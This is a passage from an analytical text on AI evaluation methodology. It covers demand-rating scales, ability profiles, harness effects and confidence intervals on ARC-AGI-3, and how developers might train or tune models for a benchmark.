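Triangulation requires experts to annotate every task. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", instead uses a language model to annotate questions on many subjects. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. For example, a story about a person's false belief might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

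Two of the scales measure confounds. "Atypicality" is how unusual a question is, so a low rating suggests a risk of contamination. "Volume" is how long the task would take a competent person, which matters because ten easy sums give more chances for a slip than one but don't require better arithmetic. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They fit a logistic curve to the model's success rates at each level of demand and find the level where success falls to 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, that level is 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding thousands of level-5 questions would lower the model's average score but leave this estimate unchanged.

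The selection doesn't fully isolate an ability, though, because it removes questions with a higher demand on another scale but keeps those with an equal demand. A level-4 question about natural science may also require level-4 logical reasoning, and a wrong answer could result from a lack of either.

Zhou and colleagues also predicted whether each of 15 models would answer a particular question correctly. For each model, they trained a program on the question ratings and the model's past results. They compared these programs with a fine-tuned language model and a method based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words), both of which use the wording of the questions instead of the ratings.

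The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the models with more weight on the stronger ones. AUROC is the probability that a method assigns a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.50, and perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
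| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings help most with unfamiliar benchmarks, where the methods based on wording do much worse. But the AUROC on new benchmarks was only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study. Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure resembles GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, but AUROC does not measure the share of predictions that were correct.

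The results support the ratings more than the ability profiles. The program learns directly which ratings go with failure, without using a model's profile. Six of the ratings predict about as well as the full set, so good predictions don't show that the 18 abilities are distinct. It is also unclear how well the method would work for agents. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks test agent-like functions such as interacting with an environment and adapting decisions.

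A follow-up study, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), links the levels to the share of the world's population that could answer each question, to give them a clearer meaning. Test results rarely come from a representative sample of humanity, so the study uses a language model to help adjust them for demographic differences.

### Mislabelled and overlapping demands

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) combined ADeLe's ratings with a measurement layout, which estimates all the abilities together. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, independently rated more than 19,000 benchmark questions for 18 capabilities.

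The two raters' scores were almost unrelated for two capabilities, so the researchers dropped those capabilities. One was prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later, and the other was attention and inhibitory control. For the remaining 16, the correlations between the raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.81.

Raters can agree on a rating that is wrong. Both might give a letter-counting question a low demand rating because people find it easy, even though tokenization can make it hard for a language model. A reader of the layout would then mistakenly attribute the model's failures to some other ability.

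Demands also tended to rise together, because hard questions are often hard in several ways. This is the same problem as with the equal-demand tasks for agents A and B. Prunty and colleagues therefore merged the 16 capabilities into eight groups. This makes the estimates easier to separate, but the profile can no longer show differences between capabilities in the same group.

### Can one strength make up for another?

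The estimates also depend on the rule for combining abilities. The rule for agents A and B was a product. If the chance of success depended instead on the average amount by which the abilities exceeded the demands, both agents would have a 73% chance at the memory task and at the navigation task. No number of attempts at the four tasks could then distinguish the two agents.

Prunty and colleagues modelled how abilities combine to produce success, using a rule with an adjustable setting. At one extreme the rule averages the abilities, and at the other the weakest ability alone determines success. They simulated 20 agents with known abilities and checked how well they could estimate those abilities at different settings. Every question required the ability to integrate and control information, but with averaging, the correlation between its true and estimated values was only 0.61. At an intermediate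 setting this rose to 0.83, although the correlation for instrumental reasoning fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

The researchers chose the intermediate setting because it gave the best result for the worst-recovered ability. But they used the same rule to simulate the results and to analyse them, so the test can't show whether real tasks follow that rule. They acknowledge this and leave the question for future work.

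They then used the rule to profile six real models from Google and OpenAI. The models were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence. Both ends of this profile are uncertain. The method had the most trouble separating the three weakest abilities from others. The average estimate for factual knowledge was 5.6, but no question had a demand as high as 5, so that estimate depends heavily on the assumed rule.

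### Few tasks and few systems

Item response theory needs many test-takers to estimate the properties of each task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used only 24 models, so it estimated each task's difficulty and discrimination from 24 pass-or-fail results. It kept the estimates stable by assuming in advance which values were plausible. Bulut cites Jiang and colleagues' warning that even 30 test-takers give poor estimates.

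The problem largely disappears with enough systems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When it estimated the questions' difficulties separately from two groups of 500 models, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.99. Agents are much more expensive to test, since a single attempt at a long task can take hours, so few agent benchmarks will have results from 1,000 systems.

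On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut found that ability estimates from the two-parameter model and the simpler Rasch model, which ignores differences in how sharply tasks separate stronger agents from weaker ones, correlated at 0.995. Ignoring those differences therefore hardly changed the ranking.

Triangulation can work with a single agent, but the results may show only how its abilities compare with one another, not how high they are overall. Prunty and colleagues' layout includes a constant that raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. Raising the abilities and lowering the constant to compensate leaves the predictions exactly the same. When they estimated a separate constant for each simulated agent, the correlation between true and estimated overall ability was 0.12, compared with 0.98 when all the agents shared one constant. Sharing the constant makes each agent's profile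 depend partly on the other agents, which Burden and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

Separating a model's effect from its harness's also requires testing models in several harnesses. Bulut split each agent's ability into parts due to the model, the harness and the particular combination of the two. Across all 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified, harnesses seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data could hardly separate the two effects. Among the 35 entries where models and harnesses overlapped, the harness's share was 14%, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for which more than half of the models appeared in several harnesses, the share was 8%, with a range of 4% to 14%.

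## What makes two systems' scores comparable?

Bulut's estimates suggest that the harness accounts for a modest share of the differences between agents on coding and command-line tasks. It can matter far more on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with one harness and 100% with another. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier work the model could keep.

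A score depends on both the model and its harness, so anyone comparing two models has to decide which harness gives the fairer comparison. They also have to consider how much of the difference could be luck, because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

### What the model could remember

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI looked through the model's attempts and traced much of its confusion to two features of the official harness.

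One was how the harness handled private reasoning, which a model writes before it replies. The harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again on each turn.

The other was a limit on the history. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 42 frames at most. People take about 50 actions on the sixth level of vc33, so for a model playing at that pace, the harness would have dropped the start of the level before the model reached the end.

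OpenAI wrote its own version of the harness with two settings that it uses in its products. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. The second, called compaction, summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary instead of dropping the oldest part. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

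OpenAI doesn't give a separate score for each setting. It reports that the model thought less before each action once it could see its old reasoning, and that compaction then raised the score further, but it doesn't say by how much. The effect of each setting may also depend on the other, as with the letters and the solver in the Rubik's cube experiment. The limit also changed slightly, from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens (chunks of text). OpenAI considers the two limits similar because most of the text consists of grids in which each character is one token.

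### Two official conditions

François Chollet of ARC Prize largely accepts OpenAI's point. In an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that any customer can switch on. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are public.

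ARC Prize now reports results under the two conditions defined in its *Official Testing Policy*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the model provider's own features for managing long conversations. For OpenAI's models, these conditions are the two settings from the July experiment.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model with published results for both. ARC Prize tested it at six reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The table rounds costs to the nearest $100.

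| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The Provider Adapter was better and cheaper than the Standard harness at every level. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

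ARC Prize adds that the Provider Adapter was 3.66 times faster than the Standard harness and used 49% fewer tokens. The token figure covers only the 167 combinations of game and effort level in which the model finished the game in both harnesses, so the saving over all the games could be quite different.

### Comparisons that mix conditions

After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9%, obtained with the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, obtained with July's official harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mistake and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made it too. Comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% is better, and still shows a very large improvement in two months.

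An earlier comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 used scores from different harnesses and different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from OpenAI's harness and the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2%, from the same month, came from ARC Prize's harness and its semi-private games. Even with the harness held constant, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation also had time to test Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one effort level, "High", so its best possible score is unknown.

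ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores for all three generations of the benchmark, makes such mistakes easy. Its November 2026 version gives one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model without naming the harness, so GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% appear in the same column. It also gives 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 2.55% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, although the two had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%). The Claude model may be much better at learning by acting, or the two may have played in different harnesses, in which case part of the gap comes from the harnesses.

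The next table lists the conditions separately for some of the leading models. The first three models' scores come from the official harness as it was before ARC Prize introduced the two labels.

| | Standard or earlier official harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
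| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the list that doesn't name harnesses. That list's scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 match the Provider Adapter scores that Faisal reports, so the 97.7% is very probably a Provider Adapter score too.

Even the scores in the first column don't all come from the same prompt, because ARC Prize changed its default during 2026. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5%, links to a revised prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward from one action to the next. A model tested without that invitation might have scored lower for that reason alone. The revision can hardly explain a rise from 0.4% to 81.2%, but it could affect a comparison between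 two early scores that differ by a percentage point.

The harness also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by two in the Provider Adapter.

### Which harness gives the fairer comparison?

ARC Prize argues that a shared interface allows "apples-to-apples" comparisons. If each provider supplies its own settings, comparing two models also means comparing two companies' software for managing conversations. Everything the model carries forward is visible in the Standard harness, but ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

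OpenAI argues that the Standard conditions are artificial because it trains its models with their reasoning retained and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A harness that deletes the reasoning measures a version of the model that few customers use. The settings that retain reasoning are also ordinary ones that any developer can turn on.

A shared interface doesn't affect every system equally. Moving from the Provider Adapter to the Standard harness lowered Claude Fable 5.2's score by about 17 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more when that reasoning is no longer available. In July it was also unclear to what extent the models really shared an interface. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked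 features Anthropic's already offered.

The Provider Adapter has a different drawback. It no longer separates the strongest models. The three newest models in the table score between 97.5% and 100% with the adapter, and between 49.8% and 81.2% in the Standard harness. The Standard harness's wider spread is an advantage only if it reflects an ability that matters for the comparison.

Which harness's scores are more useful depends on how the model will be used. The Provider Adapter scores are more relevant to a company that plans to build on OpenAI's own service, with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. If a company's software stores only visible text so that it can switch between providers, its setup will be closer to the Standard harness. For that company, Claude Fable 5.2 may be the better model even though GPT-6.2 Astra has the perfect score.

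### Which ability does the gap reflect?

In the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down. GPT-6 Astra was good at this compared with earlier models. In a game called s5i5, it invented a compact notation to record the lengths of the moving parts, the positions of the controls and the order of its planned moves. ARC Prize found its notes unusually precise and dense. At maximum effort, Astra still scored 36 points lower in the Standard harness than in the Provider Adapter. Its notes may have left out something it later needed, or it may have had the right notes and used them badly, but the scores don't show which.

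Deciding what to record is a useful ability, but it isn't one of the four that ARC Prize designed the games to test, so note-taking confounds claims about those four. ARC Prize responds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to acquire any skill a human can, should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That may be a reasonable requirement for AGI, but it doesn't make a low Standard score evidence of poor exploration or planning.

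The human study gives another reason for caution. The people who set the baseline remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so they didn't have to work out the game again after every key press. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human conditions in this respect, but not identical, because retained text doesn't fade as a person's memory does. ARC Prize raises a similar concern about PRO-LONG, a harness that also lets the model write and run code. Astra used it to build maze solvers and other tools, while the human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

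With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness, a gap of 61.5 points. Retained reasoning can't easily explain this gap, because there should be little or no private reasoning to keep. The handling of older moves and observations is a more likely explanation, at least at this setting.

Astra did worse in the Standard harness with "low" effort (17.5%) than with none, and private reasoning might help explain why. At "none", any working the model does has to appear in its visible reply, where it can become part of the notes. At "low", some of that working may move into private reasoning, which the model then loses. A little reasoning could therefore leave it with poorer notes, while more reasoning might help enough on each turn to make up for the loss. ARC Prize doesn't explain the dip, and this explanation is untested, but comparing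 the notes from the two runs would be a good first check.

A cleaner test would vary the two settings separately, by running all four combinations of keeping or discarding the private reasoning and summarising or dropping old messages. OpenAI's experiment covers only two of the four, with both settings off and with both on.

Notes can also work well when the harness gives the model better ways to keep them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model. The agent tests its ideas with short series of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context window fills up. It ran on a single graphics processor for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC Prize competition. That is higher than GPT-6.2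 Astra's Standard score, but the agent used a different harness and ran in a separate competition with its own hardware and time limits, so the comparison can't show which model is better. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including how the team trained and compressed the model, so better note-keeping is only part of the explanation.

### Effort and cost

In both harnesses, Astra's run at maximum reasoning effort was the cheapest of the six and its run with no reasoning effort was the most expensive, although more reasoning usually costs more. This is likely because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves, and each move adds the cost of rereading the history. In the Standard harness, the lower settings also produced worse results than maximum effort.

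Across the 55 games in the semi-private set, Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost about $475 per game, and its best run in the Provider Adapter cost about $342. Human participants earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. These figures aren't directly comparable, because ARC Prize uses the retail price of a model's output, while most of the human payment was for attending.

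Cost can also affect the score itself. The testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that if a model can't produce full results, the remaining tasks count as incorrect. If ARC Prize stopped a run for reaching the limit, the model would lose points for being expensive, whatever its ability. A harness that wastes tokens makes a run reach the limit sooner.

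ARC Prize doesn't seem to apply the limit consistently. After Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it, the foundation announced a fixed maximum cost per game. All 12 of GPT-6 Astra's runs then cost more than $17,000. If one model's budget can be five times another's, readers need to know both budgets to compare the scores.

### How much of a difference could be luck?

ARC Prize bases each published score on a single run. TNW reports that OpenAI put the usual noise in evaluations generally at a few percentage points. ARC-AGI-3 scores have two main sources of luck. A model might score higher or lower if it played the same games again, or if it played a different set of games of the same kind.

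A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the score. For an average over *n* games, the usual 95% interval extends on each side by

margin = 1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the game scores, a measure of how widely they spread. If researchers drew many sets of games and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average.

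The published totals don't include *s*, so we assume it is 35 points, which is plausible if a model finishes most games efficiently and fails badly at some. With 55 games, the margin is 1.96 × 35 ÷ √55, or about 9 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's Standard score of 70.3% then has an interval from 61% to 80%, and Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% has one from 72% to 90%. In the worst case, where Astra scores either 0 or 100 on every game, *s* would be about 46 points and its margin 12.

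The overlap between the two intervals doesn't show whether Claude is ahead. If the models had played separate sets of games, the margin of error on the 10.9-point difference between them would be about 13 points. The interval would then run from −2 to 24, so the models could be equally good.

However, both models played the same games, and a game that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired comparison accounts for this by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each game, then calculating the margin from the spread of those differences. If the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin is 1.96 × 25 ÷ √55, or about 7 points. The interval then runs from 4 to 18, and Claude's lead is unlikely to be luck. The totals are the same in both calculations, so a reader who sees only the totals can't tell which conclusion is right. ARC Prize could resolve this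 by publishing each model's score on every semi-private game, which wouldn't reveal the games.

Repeating the runs would also help, but only to a limited extent for a single score. Suppose a model's score on the same game varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points. The rest of the 35-point spread comes from differences between games, which repeated runs don't reduce. The table gives the 95% margins under these assumptions.

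| | One run per model | Five runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | ±9.2 | ±8.5 |
| Difference between two models, unpaired | ±13.1 | ±12.1 |
| Difference between two models, paired | ±6.6 | ±4.3 |

Running GPT-6 Astra five times at maximum effort in the Standard harness would cost about $130,000 and narrow the margin of error on its score by less than a point. Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation between games, so luck in each run accounts for a larger share of the remaining variation.

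### Levels, games and sample size

Each of the 55 games has several levels, but the levels shouldn't be counted as separate results, because results within a game are related. An agent that misunderstands the rules will probably do badly on every later level, and it can't attempt the third level without finishing the second. If each game had seven levels, counting them separately would give 385 results. Using that number in the formula, with the same spread of 35 points, would wrongly shrink the margin from 9 points to 3.5.

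Statisticians correct for such grouping by estimating how many independent results the data are worth:

effective number = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

Here *N* is the total number of levels, *m* is the number in each game, and *r* is the correlation between levels of the same game. If *r* is 0.6, the 385 levels are equivalent to 385 ÷ 4.6, or about 84 independent results. If *r* is 1, they are equivalent to only 55. Calculating one score per game and treating the games as the sample, as in the margins above, avoids having to estimate *r*.

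The same problem affects tests with many random versions of one task. KidGym's 100 rounds of a maze task measure a model's success at that task quite precisely, but they count as only one sample of how well the model plans in general.

### The best of several scores

Testing a model in several ways and reporting the highest score adds another bias. Astra's 99.9% was the best of six Provider Adapter results, which averaged 98.3%. According to TNW, OpenAI's draft announcement to journalists gave 98.6%, the same as the result at maximum effort, while the published version gave 99.99%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it "benchmaxxing" when evaluations are rerun under different conditions until the score improves. The bias is small here because all six scores are high. It would matter more for a model whose six scores were further apart, and most of all if that model were compared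 with Claude Opus 5, which had only one score. Testers could avoid the bias by choosing the effort level on the public games and then testing only that level on the semi-private ones.

However, chance is a poor explanation for the dip at "low" effort. The observed difference between "none" and "low" is 17.7 points, and the margin for that difference is about 16 points even with the largest possible spread of game scores and without pairing. A fault that affected a whole run, such as repeated connection failures, could still have caused the dip, because the margin covers only luck that varies from game to game.

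The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable near 100%. If a model gets a perfect score on every game, the scores have no spread and the calculated margin is zero. Vals AI, an evaluation company, prints a margin beside most of its scores, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a score of 100.00% ± 0.00. A model with a perfect record could still fail in later games. If GPT-6.2 Astra failed 5% of all games of this kind, it would still have about a 6% chance of completing 55 of them without a failure.

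The top Provider Adapter scores differ by very few games. Each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 percentage points, so Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% is equivalent to losing about 1.3 games and Gemini 4 Argon's 97.5% to losing about 1.4. A second run could easily change their order.

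## How do designers stop systems being trained or tuned for the test?

A margin of error accounts for luck, but a score can also be too high because developers trained or tuned the system for the test. Repeating the run won't reveal this, because the system will do well every time.

A company that wanted a high score on ARC-AGI-3 could train its model on the games in the test, so that the model memorises what to do. It could also train the model on thousands of other games in the same style, so that little in the test is new to it. Or it could write a harness with tools and instructions that suit the published games, without changing the model. Keeping the test secret prevents memorisation, but does much less against training on similar games or tuning a harness, because anyone can see from the 25 public games what the test looks like.

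Practising on grid games is a confound for ARC-AGI-3 because the benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Such practice would be a reasonable way to improve if the benchmark were meant to measure how well a system plays grid games.

### Training on similar puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 had private test puzzles, each with its own rule, so memorising the public ones could not help much. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers can get round this without seeing the private puzzles. A developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, keeps the solutions that a program can confirm, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model will already have solved something similar to many of the private ones.

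NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, has openly trained on invented puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team won the 2025 competition with 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using a small model and large amounts of synthetic data. NVARC also trained its model on each test puzzle's examples during the test, so the score doesn't show how much the invented puzzles contributed.

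Commercial developers rarely say what they train on, so outsiders have to look for traces of test data in a model's output. Language models receive ARC puzzles as tables of digits, while people see each digit as a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the model's reasoning, which includes "Target is Green (3)" and refers to 6 as magenta. Both match ARC's official colour code. Even a model that knew the ten colours but guessed which digit had which would get both right only about one time in 90.

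The quotation is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material and that the model recognised the format. It doesn't show that Gemini had seen a private puzzle, that Google had trained it on invented ones, or that recognising the format raised its score. The first ARC puzzles came out in 2019, and people have posted the colour code in programs and discussions, so a model could learn the code from ordinary web text. ARC Prize believes that models did train on a dense sample of ARC-like puzzles, but leaves open whether developers intended this.

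Researchers could test how much familiarity with ARC affects scores by swapping digits throughout a puzzle, for example by changing every 3 to a 7. The rule would usually stay the same, so a model that works out each rule from the examples should do about as well as before, while one that relies on familiarity might do worse.

Lower scores on hidden puzzles are another possible sign of training on the public ones. The Decoder reports that Poetiq, a company that builds harnesses for ARC puzzles, found many language models doing significantly worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones. But according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 are easier than the semi-private ones, so some drop is normal on that benchmark. The two sets in ARC-AGI-2 are much closer in difficulty, so a large drop there is more suspicious.

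Similar doubts arose about ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, far above earlier models. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games, though there is no direct evidence that it did. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. If its ARC-AGI-3 score came from a general improvement in learning, it would more likely have led on Witness than tied. But ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for either of those models, so it isn't clear that Opus 5 would beat them there either.

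### Harnesses tuned on public games

A harness can do well on the public games without any intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released one that only replays moves recorded from people. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness scored 100%, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists it at 95.3%.

Most tuning is less obvious. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. With the Duke University harness described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. It scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness's success on games its designers have seen doesn't carry over to other games.

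These two results only weakly support that conclusion. The game tr87 wasn't among the three the researchers worked with, so their success seems to have carried over to it. And bp35 was also hard for people in the human study.

The average over all the public games also suggests that some of the benefit carried over to other games. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists a harness from the same Duke team at 50.2%. Even if it scored 100% on the three games used for development, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. If the team had still seen only those three games, its harness helped a great deal with unfamiliar ones.

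The harness could still be useful only for games of this type. ARC Prize distinguishes "task-specific" overfitting, where a developer prepares for particular public games, from "domain-specific" overfitting, where a developer prepares for ARC-AGI-3 in general. Testing on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games can expose the task-specific kind. To detect the domain-specific kind, researchers would have to run the same harness on something quite different, such as Witness or a set of office tasks.

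A specialised harness can raise a score greatly. With OpenAI's general settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the same model scored 95.35% with a harness called Schema. Like Tycho, Schema has the model write a program of each game's rules and test it. This is a sensible way to learn any game, so Schema may well work on hidden games too. Its public score can't show whether it does, because Schema's designers could see all 25 public games while they worked.

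ARC Prize keeps such results off its official leaderboard, where it allows only general-purpose settings. This rule is hard to enforce because successful techniques tend to move from harnesses into models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1. The paper predicts that the best harness ideas will also be built into models. Once a company has built a technique into its service, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was designed for general use or for ARC-AGI-3.

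ARC Prize also requires a company's model service to earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for the verified leaderboard. Its reasoning is that a company with many customers needs a model that is good at more than ARC. The rule probably does discourage extreme specialisation, but a large company can add some ARC-style training without making its model worse at anything else. The rule also excludes smaller developers whose models may not be specialised at all.

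### Semi-private and fully private games

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC Prize reversed the balance because it intends the public games as a demonstration, whereas the earlier public puzzles were also training material.

Commercial models get their official scores on the semi-private games. These models run on their providers' computers, so ARC Prize has to send them every frame. A provider that stored the frames and the model's moves could reconstruct much of each game, so ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to keep the data. It also leaves web search off, since a search could leak details of a game to other sites.

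These agreements rely on trust, and the risk of leakage grows with use. Between July and November 2026, ARC Prize listed ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 model releases from eight companies. GPT-6 Astra alone played the semi-private set 12 times. ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. Its long-term answer is to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between a model's public and semi-private scores. Anyone can train on the public games, so a model trained on them should score higher there. According to ARC Prize's policy, if the gap narrows over time, the semi-private games may have leaked too. But the gap can also narrow because models have improved. A model that scores close to 100% on both sets has almost no gap, whether it learned the games during the test or before it.

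ARC Prize's documents also conflict on which set is harder. The April 2026 paper describes the public games as "materially easier", while the November policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and states that semi-private scores should be higher. The policy doesn't explain the reversal. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description, but this is one model with one run on each set. Until it is clear what gap a model with no prior exposure would show, the observed gap is poor evidence of leakage.

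The fully private games are better protected. ARC Prize uses them for its annual competition, and Faisal reports that all the winning entries in 2026 can run offline, so the organisers can run an entry without sending the games to its developers. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

This protection excludes any model available only through its provider's servers, including most of the strongest. The competition also allows entrants to build systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3. General-purpose models therefore play games that are more likely to leak, while the best-protected games are used to test highly specialised systems.

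A secret set can also lose value without any leak, because entrants learn a little from each score. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, or about ten per team. A team that tries ten versions and keeps the best is partly choosing the one that happened to suit those puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to use one set of 120 puzzles for the scores shown during the competition and another for the final scores.

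### Private games of a different kind

If hidden tasks closely resemble public ones, a system can prepare for them without seeing them. ARC Prize therefore gave the private games of ARC-AGI-3 a wider range of mechanics than the public ones, with limited overlap between the two sets. Training a model on even a great many variations of the 25 public games would cover only part of what the private games require.

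This makes the score gap even harder to interpret. A much lower score on the hidden set suggests that the model had practised on the public one if both sets contain the same kinds of task at the same difficulty. But if the hidden games have different rules, the model may do worse simply because those rules are harder for it. A small set of hidden games matched to the public ones would let ARC Prize check for memorisation separately.

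The private games are also unusual only compared with the public ones. All of them use the same grid, the same seven actions and a series of levels that starts with a tutorial. A company could invent thousands of games in this format, with much more varied rules than the public set has, and some would probably resemble private games.

ARC Prize also checks that its games differ from one another, using the program-length test described earlier. Two games fail if one program that solves both is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. This is reasonable, because a shared program can be that much shorter only if the games have a lot in common.

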